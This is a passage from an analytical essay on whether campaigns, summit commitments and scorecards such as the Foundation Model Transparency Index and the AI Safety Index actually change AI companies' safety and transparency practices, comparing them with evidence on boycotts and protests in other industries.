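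The most plausible explanation is that the law gave both companies a reason to reopen their policies, AIWI was asking for publication just as they did so, and Anthropic was willing. AIWI has a good claim to have contributed, but the comparison doesn't show that Anthropic would have kept its policy private without the campaign.

### A shared deadline for safety frameworks

The Seoul commitments allow a comparison between more companies. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework by the summit in France the following February. Judging by METR's list, ten had published one by December 2025, but some of them did so for reasons unrelated to the promise.

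| First framework | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Summer 2024 | Naver |
| February 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft |
| Draft in February 2025, finished version in August | xAI |
| A partial substitute | IBM, Samsung |
| None by December 2025 | Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

(The Future of Life Institute recorded Zhipu, now called Z.ai, as having published a framework in November 2025, but METR's list and the institute's own 2026 index both contradict this.)

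The promise can't have caused the three frameworks that came before it, so it could have produced at most seven first frameworks among the sixteen companies. Reporting the ten publications as a 63% success rate would credit the summit with three frameworks that already existed.

Five of the seven appeared in the month of the deadline. If each of the five companies had been equally likely to publish in any of the roughly nine months between the summits, the chance of all five publishing in the last month would be about 1 in 59,000. The companies were watching one another, so the true odds are less extreme, but the deadline clearly affected when they published. It is harder to tell whether the deadline affected their decision to publish at all, because a company that meant to publish anyway had good reason to wait until the deadline month, when it would get credit for keeping a promise.

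The deadline had less effect on the quality of the frameworks. The Midas Project judged that ten of the sixteen companies had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment, and it gave six of them an F. Meta was among the ten even though it had published on time. The group found the risk thresholds vague in all the frameworks, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft. Its highest grade, a B-, went to Anthropic, which had written its first framework eight months before the Seoul summit. The shared deadline therefore did not produce the highest-graded framework, although Anthropic had revised it since.

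xAI's finished framework came six months late. By then there was another possible cause, because the EU's duties on developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, the month in which xAI published, and xAI had signed the safety chapter of the EU's code. Its February draft is better evidence for the influence of the Seoul deadline. The August version may owe more to Brussels, or to the critics who kept pointing out that it was missing.

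Mistral had signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU code, but in June 2026 it still had no published framework. Neither set of governments had visibly penalized it for this.

### Cognition and the companies that never signed

Cognition, the target of The Midas Project's first major campaign, had made no promise at Seoul. The group announced the campaign on 13 June 2024, after Cognition did not answer its emails. It demanded a safety policy based on testing Devin, Cognition's coding agent, for dangers.

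Cognition published its *Acceptable Use Policy* 83 days later, on 4 September 2024, according to the policy's changelog. The policy forbids customers to use the company's products for purposes such as spam, malware and unauthorised monitoring. Campaigners had asked for rules for the company itself, but the policy contains no commitment to test Devin for dangers before a release, and Cognition had not added one by the revision of January 2026.

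In a later appeal for funding, the founder of The Midas Project described the policy as a response from the company. Only the order of events supports this. Software companies routinely set rules for their customers, and a company selling an agent that can browse the web and run code would soon have needed some. The rest of the appeal is more credible because it goes against the group's interest. The founder wrote that the campaign had not been strong enough, and that its "weak track record" was probably the best argument against funding the group.

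The demand may also have been a poor fit for Cognition. One commenter on The Midas Project's announcement thought the company mostly built on other developers' models rather than training its own. Those developers could do much of the testing, although an agent that acts on its own can pose dangers that the underlying model doesn't.

Magic, another start-up that builds AI for programmers, published a safety framework in the summer of 2024, within weeks of the start of the Cognition campaign, which did not target Magic. The Midas Project probably chose Cognition because it was so far behind on safety, and a company like that is less likely to publish a framework, whatever campaigners do. Comparing only these two companies would therefore make campaigning appear to prevent safety policies. Magic counts as a signatory that published, but it joined the Seoul commitments only after publishing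 its framework.

Self-selection affects every comparison between companies that signed and companies that did not. The sixteen companies signed voluntarily. Those that already had a framework, or were writing one, could sign with almost no extra work, while a company that disliked the idea could stay away. Signatories would then publish frameworks more often than other companies even if signing had no effect.

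Of the nine companies in the institute's 2026 index, seven had signed the Seoul commitments, and five of those had published a framework. The two that had not signed, DeepSeek and Alibaba, had not published one. But three of the five had their frameworks before they signed. Excluding those three shrinks the apparent effect of signing to two out of four signatories with a framework, compared with none out of two non-signatories, a difference that could easily be chance.

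Both companies that had not signed are Chinese, so they also differ from most of the signatories in their government, their customers and the laws they face. It is fairer to compare them with the Chinese companies that did sign, Zhipu and later 01.AI and Minimax. METR listed no framework from any of those three in December 2025, so signing made no visible difference to publication among Chinese developers. It may have made a difference elsewhere, but testing that would require an American or European developer that was willing to sign in 2024 and that the governments accidentally left out.

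## Repeated scorecards of company behaviour

Scorecards give a much broader basis for comparing companies such as Anthropic and Google than a single published policy does. Researchers grade the companies on dozens of questions and repeat the exercise a year or so later, which seems to provide the before-and-after record that most campaigns lack. Publishing the grades also puts pressure on the companies, since few of them like to come last. But if companies respond by adjusting their documents to score well, the scores are no longer a neutral measure of what a law or a protest achieved.

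### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A team based mainly at Stanford University has published the Foundation Model Transparency Index three times. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The index scores what a company discloses about its main model on 100 yes-or-no indicators, worth a point each. They cover the data, labour and computing power that went into the model, its abilities and risks, and how people use it. One indicator is whether the company reveals what it pays the workers who prepare its training data. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) listed encouraging companies to share more as one of its aims, so its creators meant it as pressure from the start.

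The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and just under 41 in December 2025, which the latest paper's abstract rounds down to 40. The team changed how it measured companies both times, so the apparent rise in openness over the first seven months, and the later loss of most of it, may partly reflect the changes in method.

For the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they kept the same indicators but invited 19 companies to submit their own reports, and 14 did. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that these companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which raised the average score by 14.2 points. Without that information, the average would have been about 44, only 7 points higher than in 2023. Some of those 7 points may come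 from already public facts that the researchers had missed. The group of companies also changed, since two from the first round declined to take part and six joined.

The 14.2 points are still good evidence of influence, because companies released the information in their reports for the index or updated their documents in response to it. For example, AI21 Labs and Writer, two smaller developers, disclosed the carbon emissions from building their models. They probably would not both have done so at that moment if nobody had asked. This shows that companies will answer questions, but not that a bad grade shames them into changing. Some answers also required companies to give up nothing. The average score on data labour rose from 17% to 50%, largely because more companies stated that they used no outside workers.

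An analyst can separate the effect of a grade from the effect of a questionnaire by comparing companies that already had a grade with companies that did not. Bommasani and colleagues cite as a precedent a 2017 test of face-recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, which found large gaps in accuracy between demographic groups. A year later those three had much smaller gaps, while Amazon and Kairos, which nobody had tested in the first round, had gaps like those of the original three in 2017. In the 2024 transparency index, however, the eight returning companies and the six newcomers both averaged about 58 points. An earlier public grade therefore gave no visible advantage, although the newcomers had volunteered and could read the 2023 indicators before writing their reports.

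### The fall in 2025

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the index, kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged. It added 55 new ones and adapted the other 36 from old ones, often making them stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several of its model's abilities, but now it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

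The team also added four low-scoring companies: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), Midjourney (14) and xAI (14). The average for the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell from 55 to 49, so about 11 of the 17 points that the overall average lost came from changes in which companies were scored.

Company cooperation also fell in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), with 30% of the companies contacted agreeing to submit reports, down from 74%. The team wrote reports for six of the others, and these averaged 25 points, against 54 for the reports that companies wrote themselves. Only a company can release information that isn't public yet, and secretive companies are less likely to volunteer. Both reasons probably matter, because the gap was much smaller (3.5 points against 4.6) on six indicators that outsiders can check without a company's help, such as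 whether it has released the model's weights. Anthropic's loss of five points may only reflect its switch from writing its own report to commenting on the team's.

The team has scored six companies in every round:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
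| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average | 36 | 54 | 43 |

Meta's 29-point fall is the hardest to explain by changes in measurement. Meta wrote its own report in both 2024 and 2025, and the new indicators did not force scores down, since IBM rose from 64 to 95 on them. Meta also described which behaviours it restricted in Llama 2, but published neither such a description nor a technical report for Llama 4. OpenAI likewise stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. These withdrawals are better evidence of growing secrecy than Meta's lower score, because some of that drop must come from the new questions.

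Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid particularly low scores but have no incentive to be highly transparent. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46, well below the highest scores and well above the lowest. This fits the theory, but so does the simpler explanation that these companies face similar copyright lawsuits and guard similar trade secrets. Meta's fall from first to last among the six companies in the table fits the theory less well, because a company that cared about its ranking would presumably have tried to prevent it.

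The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, which have their own reasons to ask what is in a model. IBM also advertises its models as trustworthy. Commercial interest explains the three companies' scores at least as well as the index does, though Wan and colleagues count them as evidence that an index can improve companies' incentives.

### One round of grades for the White House promises

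Wang and colleagues used a similar method for the White House commitments. They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 76% of the time, compared with about 85% in the first two rounds of the transparency index. Agreement was lower partly because the promises were vague. Company scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

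Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where eleven got zero. The abstract gives an average of 17% for this area and the results section gives 22.9%. The lower figure must be right, because with eleven companies at zero and none with full marks, the average cannot exceed 21%. A low score here doesn't prove poor security, since companies have good reasons not to describe their defences. High scores can be equally misleading. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of them made no models that generate either and got the points automatically.

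This study can't show what the promises changed, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. A company that was already publishing its safety tests in June 2023 would get the same points as one that started because of the White House. The researchers' automated search covered each company's actions since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first signatures. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%, but the July group included most of the leading developers, which may already have been ahead.

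A second round of scoring would show changes since 2024, but not their cause. It would be more useful to apply the same 30 indicators to archived web pages from June 2023 and to a few similar companies that never signed.

The 2025 transparency index partly revisits weight security. Eight of its 13 companies disclosed how they prevent theft of their models, and Wan and colleagues credit their own index with some of those disclosures. But only six companies appear in both studies, and the two tests differ, so the change from five of 16 companies to eight of 13 doesn't measure progress.

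### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute describes its index as a way of "creating reputational pressure". The first edition, in November 2024, covered six companies, and the fourth, in July 2026, covered nine. A panel of seven experts gives each company a letter grade in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, and the institute averages the grades.

The Future of Life Institute's questions change much less between editions than the transparency index's do, with 35 of the 37 indicators in July 2026 coming from the previous edition. The grading is looser, because the institute says reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator matters. Their individual grades stay confidential, and one reviewer was new. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a lower grade means a company behaved worse or the panel became stricter.

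| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score in July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

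Small differences can change a grade. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but it missed a C+ by only 0.02 points, and one passage of the full report still lists its grade as C+. A few slightly higher marks from individual reviewers would have kept it at C+. xAI's fall to an F was larger, but it had several causes. One of the two new indicators covers serious safety incidents, and reviewers criticised xAI because people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of real people, including minors. Answering the survey is also an indicator, and xAI had answered earlier surveys but not this one.

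In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, said that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions, and that more than half of the companies had taken part, after little or no interest at first. The response rate is a fact, but it shows only that companies were willing to answer the survey. The claim about internal discussions is Tegmark's own, made as head of the organisation that runs the survey, and he named no company or decision that had been affected.

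News coverage spreads the grades, and bad grades have had mixed results. In December 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) highlighted that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had some of the worst possible grades on existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that could escape human control. By the following July, Meta's overall grade had risen and DeepSeek's and xAI's had fallen, but all three companies still had an F in existential safety.

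In July 2026 the institute found that the four highest-graded companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. A year earlier, Hardin (2025), in *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*, had reported incremental progress at some companies. The 2026 finding is the index's most important, and it is evidence against the index's own influence, because reputational pressure did not stop the four companies from retreating. They might have retreated further without that pressure, but nobody can check, because the index grades every comparable company. Anthropic also kept its overall C+, so someone who followed only the overall grades would have missed its retreat.

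Axios points out that several reviewers share strong concerns about advanced AI. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which helped organise the campaign over OpenAI's restructuring. The AI Whistleblower Initiative supported the index's research on whistleblowing policies while pressing companies to publish them. A campaigner who cites a better grade as proof of success may therefore be citing a judgement that other campaigners helped make, though this doesn't make the grade wrong.

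Mistral objected that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt. Such a penalty might explain part of its low grade. But Mistral also scored only 18 in the 2025 transparency index, where developers of downloadable models did better on average. The transparency index scored Mistral on a model the company had not released for download, so the two results don't fully settle the complaint.

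### Paper compliance

Outside graders mostly see documents, so the easiest way for a company to earn a point is often to write a document. Paper compliance, which means satisfying the grader without changing what the company does, is an example of Goodhart's law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this law as the tendency, once a metric becomes a target, to optimise for the metric rather than the outcome it was meant to capture.

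The scorecards' publishers make it easier for companies to raise their scores by explaining how to do well. The Future of Life Institute lists ways for each company to improve its score "with relatively modest effort". For four of the nine companies, the list includes publishing a safety framework, which a company could do within weeks by adapting a rival's document. In 2025 the transparency team gave companies a sample answer for each indicator, and IBM copied their format almost throughout. IBM's score of 95 partly reflects how carefully it followed the instructions, though its answers may still be valuable. For example, it disclosed that one of its models cost about $10 million to build, and only one other company revealed this figure for its own model.

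The Safety Index's reviewers found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. They criticised Meta most sharply, for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Because the reviewers can weigh the evidence as they like, they can mark down a company that ignores a good policy, whereas a yes-or-no indicator for publication shows only whether the policy was published. This loose grading makes the Safety Index poor at measuring change, but it gives some protection against companies that adopt policies only on paper.

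### A scorecard that could detect an effect

A better design would start with fixed indicators. The transparency index has only nine unchanged indicators, which is too few because one extra disclosure moves a company's score on them by 11 percentage points. When a team has to update its questions, it could score every company on both the old and new lists for one year and link the two series, as statisticians do when they change the basket of goods in a price index. It should also keep a separate score based only on public documents, so that a company's refusal to send a report isn't mistaken for a change in its conduct.

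Scoring companies on the same indicators each time would show whether they changed, but showing that the grades caused the change requires a comparison group whose grades aren't public. Suppose a team scores 24 companies, publishes the grades of 12 chosen at random, and withholds the rest. Scores in the 2024 transparency index had a standard deviation of about 14 points, so a difference of less than about 11 points between the two groups could easily be due to chance, and the team could detect only a large effect. An index that left out OpenAI or Google would also be of little use to the public. The team could instead publish half the grades six months before the others, which would give it a temporary comparison group.

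Secret indicators would help to detect paper compliance. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon's and Microsoft's face-recognition systems had their smallest gaps between groups when identifying gender, a task on which researchers had publicly tested both companies. It warned that such tests may lead companies to fix only what outsiders measure. A team could draw up 40 similar indicators and publish a random 20. If companies' scores rise from 8 to 14 points on the published half and from 8 to 10 on the hidden half, about four of the six points gained on the published half come from companies working on the indicators they could see. If both halves rise equally, companies have become more open in general, but a law could have caused this as easily as the index. Companies can't work towards hidden indicators or contest their scores on them, so the team could reveal these indicators after each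 round and replace them from a reserve list.

Scorecards could also help measure other kinds of pressure if the questions are specific enough. Wan and colleagues matched some of their 2025 indicators to the training-data summary that EU law now requires, and they expect the law to raise scores on those indicators in 2026. If scores rose only on those indicators, and mainly among companies that sell in Europe, that would suggest the law was the cause. A similar rise on questions that no law covers would need another explanation.

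Scoring extra companies used to be slow, but AI is making it faster. Wan and colleagues tried an AI agent on six companies in 2025. On average, it found relevant information that people had missed on 13 indicators per company and missed information that people had found on eight. Experts still had to check its findings. If a team starts using such an agent between rounds, scores may rise simply because the agent searches better, so the team would also need to run it on archived pages from the earlier round.

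## How often campaigns succeed

The success rate of similar campaigns can serve as a starting estimate of a new campaign's chances. If 25% of them won something, the new campaign starts with about a 25% chance. Judging whether pressure caused a concession that has already happened also requires knowing how often companies make similar changes without pressure. Campaigners' lists of wins provide neither rate, because they include only successful campaigns.

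Nobody has counted campaigns against AI companies well enough to calculate how often they succeed. The best figures come from other industries, where researchers have studied hundreds of boycotts and protests.

### Boycotts of large companies

*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) studied boycotts of large listed companies between 1990 and 2005, using a sample drawn from five national American newspapers. Of 144 companies, 53 (37%) conceded, according to a summary quoted in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. Companies were more likely to concede if the boycott got a lot of press and their reputation was already slipping. Earlier falls in sales made no significant difference.

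However, King's profile at the Scholars Strategy Network gives the same study's result as 25% of boycotted firms, which would be 36 companies, not 53. A later study by King may explain the difference. It covered 133 boycotts of 177 companies, using the same number of newspapers and the same years, and about 25% of the boycotts won a concession, according to the Kellogg School of Management's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). Some boycotts had several targets, so about 33 successful boycotts could have produced 53 conceding companies. Anyone who cites one of these rates should check whether it counts boycotts or companies.

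Kellogg Insight reports that a study of 300 large corporations by McDonnell, King and Soule included 210 boycotts between 1993 and 2009, and that the company gave in to about 22% of them. This study probably shares many boycotts with the one that found 25%, since the periods overlap and King worked on both, so it adds little independent support for that figure.

The table below uses the earlier formula, (p1 − p0) / p1, to estimate what share of the concessions were due to pressure. The rates of unprompted change are invented, because all three success rates cover only boycotted companies.

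| Study | Success rate | Share due to pressure if 5% change unprompted | If 10% do | If 20% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King 2008, by company | 37% | 86% | 73% | 46% |
| King 2011, by boycott | 25% | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| McDonnell and colleagues, by boycott | 22% | 77% | 55% | 9% |

The unknown rate of unprompted change matters more than the choice of study.

### Which boycotts and targets get counted

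Newspapers ignore most small campaigns. UT News' *The Emerging Downside of Consumer Boycotts* (2017) reports that the six largest American newspapers mentioned only 213 boycotts between 1990 and 2007, about 12 a year, though activists surely called for many more. In the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?*, King says that the typical boycott has little effect on sales, so a company has little reason to respond to one that few people have heard of. A sample taken from newspapers therefore overrepresents the boycotts most likely to succeed. If newspapers cover one boycott in five, and 25% of those succeed but only 5% of the others do, the sample would show a 25% success rate when the overall rate is 9%. In this example, an estimate for a small AI protest without press coverage should start from 5%.

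Activists' choice of easy targets may affect King's results too. Companies with declining reputations may already be planning changes, so their high rate of concession doesn't prove that pressure works especially well on them. All 144 companies in King's 2008 figure were targets, so comparing them can help explain which targets give in but can't show how many would have changed if activists had left them alone.

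The study of 300 corporations is better designed for this purpose, because the researchers drew the companies at random from the Fortune 500 lists, whether or not activists had targeted them. King also argues in the study that activists make companies more receptive over time. Nike spent years denying responsibility for conditions in its suppliers' factories. After student protests in the late 1990s it adopted a code of conduct, and in 2001 it set up a committee on corporate responsibility. Someone who began studying Nike in 2002 would call it an easy target, although earlier campaigns had helped to make it one. Correcting for a company's receptiveness can therefore remove part of the effect an analyst wants to measure.

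### Protests and share prices

In 2007, King and Soule studied a different outcome, the reaction of investors. For 342 protests against listed American companies that the New York Times reported between 1962 and 1990, they calculated how far the company's share price strayed from its usual relationship with the market. For example, if a share normally moves in line with the market but stays flat on a day when the market rises 1%, its abnormal return that day is −1%. The abnormal returns from 20 days before a protest to five days after it added up to −1.03% on average.

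Much of that fall may have had other causes. The average fall shrank to 0.40% when King and Soule left out cases in which the company had other major news, such as a lawsuit, layoffs or an earnings announcement. A window that opens 20 days before a protest may also include the scandal that provoked it. The 0.30% loss over the day of the protest and the day before is less open to this objection.

To account for how activists choose targets, King and Soule compared the targeted companies with others in the same industries. They found that activists tended to pick large, financially weak companies that had faced protests before. When they adjusted the share-price results for each company's likelihood of becoming a target, the results barely changed. The adjustment can't correct for protests that the New York Times didn't report.

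The subject of a protest mattered more than its size. Stock returns were about four to six percentage points lower for protests about workers or consumers than for other protests, while the number of protesters and whether there was a boycott had no significant effect. Environmental and moral causes also had no significant effect, and most AI safety protests resemble these because they concern danger to the public at large. OpenAI's exit contracts were a labour issue, which may help explain why that story had such a fast effect. But a fall in the share price is only a possible reason to concede, and the study did not measure whether companies changed their policies.

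### Campaigns timed around shareholder meetings

*NGO Activism* (Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith, 2024) covers about 2,500 campaigns by international campaign groups against American companies. The groups were five or six times as likely to launch a campaign in the week of a company's annual shareholder meeting as in other weeks. Press coverage peaks that week, but by then most shareholders have already voted by proxy.

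New groups tended to time their campaigns to the shareholder meeting itself. Their first campaigns brought news coverage, online searches and donations, and made shareholders more likely to file a related proposal the following year, but had little effect on that year's votes or on the company's environmental and social scores. More experienced groups campaigned earlier, while votes were still open. Campaigns one to three months before the meeting raised support for related proposals by about 8% of the vote, according to a summary by Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith for ProMarket. Campaigns about six months before the meeting led to more settlements between companies and shareholders. Companies' scores improved in the year after these earlier campaigns.

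Experienced groups might have chosen easier targets, so Fioretti and colleagues tested for this in two ways. They found no systematic change in the observable traits of a group's targets as it ran more campaigns. They also used the Fashion Transparency Index, which comes out each year around the anniversary of the Rana Plaza factory collapse in Bangladesh. Whether it comes out before or after a company's meeting is unrelated to how ready that company is to change. The results were similar to those in the full sample.

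This is good evidence that timing matters, though the index covers only one industry. It is weaker evidence that the companies' conduct improved, because environmental and social scores often reward disclosure, and companies can raise them by complying only on paper. A new group can't assume it will become effective with age, since groups that last long enough to run many campaigns may have been unusually capable from the start.

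The same study found that campaigns worked best at companies with moderately concentrated ownership. A dominant shareholder can ignore the rest, while thousands of tiny shareholders are hard to organise. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, as Google's founders do at its parent company, so shareholder campaigns are likely to be weaker there than average. The more useful lesson for AI campaigners is to act while a decision is still open. A protest on the day of a model's release may attract press coverage, but it comes too late to change how the company tested that model.

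### Estimating when a company would have changed anyway

For cage-free egg pledges, an analyst can estimate the counterfactual from the trend before the campaigns began. In a hypothetical example, 100 food companies promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens by 2025. The earlier trend suggests that 10 of them would have done so by then without a campaign and the other 90 would have taken six years longer on average. If 70 of the 90 keep their promise, the campaigns gained 70 × 6 = 420 company-years of cage-free buying. If a law would have forced 30 of the 70 to switch two years later anyway, the gain falls to 40 × 6 + 30 × 2 = 300 company-years.

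Unlike a count of pledges, this method gives credit for speed and deducts broken promises. Its weak point is the trend, which earlier campaigns may already have influenced. The trend is even less reliable for AI companies, since most of the policies at issue are only a few years old and few companies have them.

### AI campaigns that did not get what they asked for

The best-known failure is the open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer announced a pause. In April, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. This could count as partial compliance, but OpenAI had released GPT-4 only weeks earlier and may not have planned to train its successor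 yet. In May, Google announced that it was already training Gemini, which it later said outperformed GPT-4 on most tests. The letter did make a much wider public aware of the risks of AI. It may also have helped lead to the White House commitments that July, though the evidence for this is mainly that they came after the letter.

In September 2025 protesters went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London. The protesters at Anthropic demanded an end to the race towards more powerful AI. Those at Google DeepMind made a smaller demand, that Hassabis publicly state that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other leading developers did the same. Neither company agreed during the strikes, and the clearest effect of the strikes was press coverage.

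An employee's campaign at Google failed the following spring. Its organiser, Alexander Turner, a research scientist at the company, describes it in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). After federal officers killed two people in January, Turner asked Google to stop serving immigration enforcement agencies. Turner emailed three chief executives within the group and got no reply. In late February the campaign turned to a contract under which the Pentagon could use Google's AI for any lawful purpose. Turner wanted Google to refuse the contract unless it included binding limits on autonomous weapons and on the use of AI to profile people in bulk.

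About 250 employees signed a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to oppose such a deal. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and an oversight system. Hassabis referred it to two senior policy staff, but Turner never received an assessment. More than 600 employees then signed a letter to Pichai. In late April the press reported that Google had signed the deal. The contract states that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto the government's lawful decisions.

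The campaign did have some lesser effects. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which was fighting the Pentagon over similar limits, after Turner asked him to. The New York Times reported that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google, partly because of staff protests in 2018 and partly because Google employees had signed the brief. Turner therefore claims only that he may have increased the Pentagon's hesitation, which is a fair reading of the evidence. The campaign on military contracts can't have caused Google's withdrawal from a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms, which happened on 11 February, two weeks before the campaign began. Dean left Google that summer to found a start-up. Turner thinks this honoured a 2018 pledge not to support autonomous weapons, but acknowledges that no public information links the departure to the contract.

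Claims about why a campaign failed need as much evidence as claims of success. Turner thinks Dean could have stopped the deal, and infers from the lack of binding limits that Dean never threatened to resign. But Google might have signed the same contract even if Dean had. Turner acknowledges that readers can't verify the descriptions of private conversations. The admission that the campaign failed is more credible, since an organiser has little reason to invent a failure.

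Staff campaigns are only partly outside pressure. Employees can refuse work, resign or reach executives directly, which most protesters can't do. Turner tried to recruit outsiders at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI in Paris. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who chairs the association's steering committee, said there that it would probably poll its members on whether to support Anthropic. By Turner's account, the poll never took place. Little outside pressure materialised, so the campaign's failure is better evidence of the limits of staff influence than of what an outside campaign might have achieved.

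Google's staff had been more successful in 2018. After they protested, the company dropped a military contract and adopted principles that ruled out AI for weapons. By 2026 Google had removed that ban, and the government was pressing hard for military use of AI. The Pentagon had threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would have stopped military contractors from using its models. How often campaigns succeed therefore depends partly on who is pressing for the opposite.

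### Whether the rates apply to AI companies

Six AI campaigns by outsiders could serve as a sample: the pause letter, the two hunger strikes, the campaign against Cognition, the call for published whistleblowing policies, and the British lawmakers' letter to Google. Two of them were followed by at least a partial concession, a rate of 33%, which is close to the figures for boycotts. None of the six won its full demand, so a stricter definition of success gives 0%. The sample also has the same bias as one taken from newspapers, because it consists of campaigns that became well known or left good records.

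The failures of the pause letter, the two strikes and the Google contract campaign are weak evidence that AI campaigns succeed less than 25% of the time. Even at a 25% success rate, four independent campaigns would all fail about 32% of the time. The case for expecting a lower rate therefore has to rest on how AI companies differ from other targets.

The obvious difference is the money at stake. A company has a financial reason to give in when it expects resistance to cost more than the concession. A restaurant chain that switches to cage-free eggs pays somewhat more for one ingredient and can estimate how much. An AI company that pauses for six months might permanently lose its lead, and nobody can say how much that would cost at most. Competition also makes AI companies more vulnerable to pressure, because a dispute that drives away a few important researchers or delays a product by weeks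 could cost them far more than a similar disruption would cost a restaurant chain.

The size of the concession demanded is therefore probably a better guide to a campaign's chances than the company's industry. OpenAI gave up a contract clause that it said it had never used, and Anthropic added a notice to a restriction that it kept. Demands of this size may well succeed about as often as boycotts of other large companies, at least when the press takes an interest. Stopping the training of more powerful models would be a much larger concession, and a starting probability of a few per cent seems more reasonable for one company acting alone. That figure is a judgement, since nobody has a sample from which to calculate it.

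There are exceptions to this pattern. OpenAI's retention of nonprofit control was a larger concession, but the attorneys general had legal power over the deal. According to Turner, Google's 2018 principles led it to abandon a bid for a $10 billion contract, so a large sum doesn't always prevent a concession. The evidence on reputation is also hard to apply to AI companies. King's 2008 study found that companies with strong reputations tend not to concede, but the Kellogg School of Management reports his later view that highly admired companies do better to concede early, because boycotts against them attract far more coverage. According to the same report, boycotts by larger, better organised groups are more likely to succeed, which is a reason to lower the estimate for the small groups behind most AI campaigns.

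### When criticism discourages partial steps

A campaign can also make companies less willing to act. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, raised this worry in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*. Campaigners had run advertisements against AI companies' safety frameworks, quoting the companies' leaders admitting that AI could end in catastrophe. Johnston thought the frameworks and the admissions were both useful, even if inadequate. If campaigners punish companies for them, executives may stop speaking openly and companies may publish less. Campaigners may also end up targeting the companies that acknowledge the danger instead of those that ignore it.

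Johnston's alternative came from animal welfare. When the restaurant chain Popeyes promised better conditions for chickens, the group Mercy for Animals publicly commended it. The group probably didn't think one promise had solved the problem, but its praise showed Popeyes and its competitors that they would face somewhat less criticism if they made progress.

One person replied that the advertisements might be justified whatever their effect on incentives. If company leaders believe their product could kill everyone, the public should know, and may reasonably ask why they are building it. Johnston agreed that the public should know, but objected to using the leaders' admissions to attack a safety policy. He argued that in a relationship that will last for years, campaigners should cooperate when a company moves towards safety and punish it when it does not. The reply was that campaigners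 saw the companies as already failing to cooperate, because they were building ever more powerful models. The disagreement is partly over whether to compare a framework with having no framework, which makes it look like progress, or with a pause, which makes it look like an excuse to continue.

Another commenter doubted that there could be too much pressure, arguing that AI leaders would not go silent because others would then dominate the public debate. The commenter added that one group could praise a company while a more radical group attacked it, and that experience in other movements suggested radicals make moderate demands easier to accept. Johnston answered that this effect applies to radical positions on an issue in general, not to attacks on the moderate reform itself. In his experience, calling cage-free eggs a sham had strengthened the myth that the reform was meaningless, despite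 evidence that it nearly halved the hours hens spent suffering. The commenter accepted this and retracted the earlier reply.

The retraction shows that Johnston's argument was persuasive, but his evidence was personal experience from another industry. The worry is most plausible for voluntary steps that a company can easily abandon, such as detailed disclosures. It is less plausible where a statute like SB 53 requires companies to publish whether or not critics will use the text against them. An analyst could test the worry by checking whether companies whose disclosures were criticized went on to publish less than similar companies that escaped criticism.

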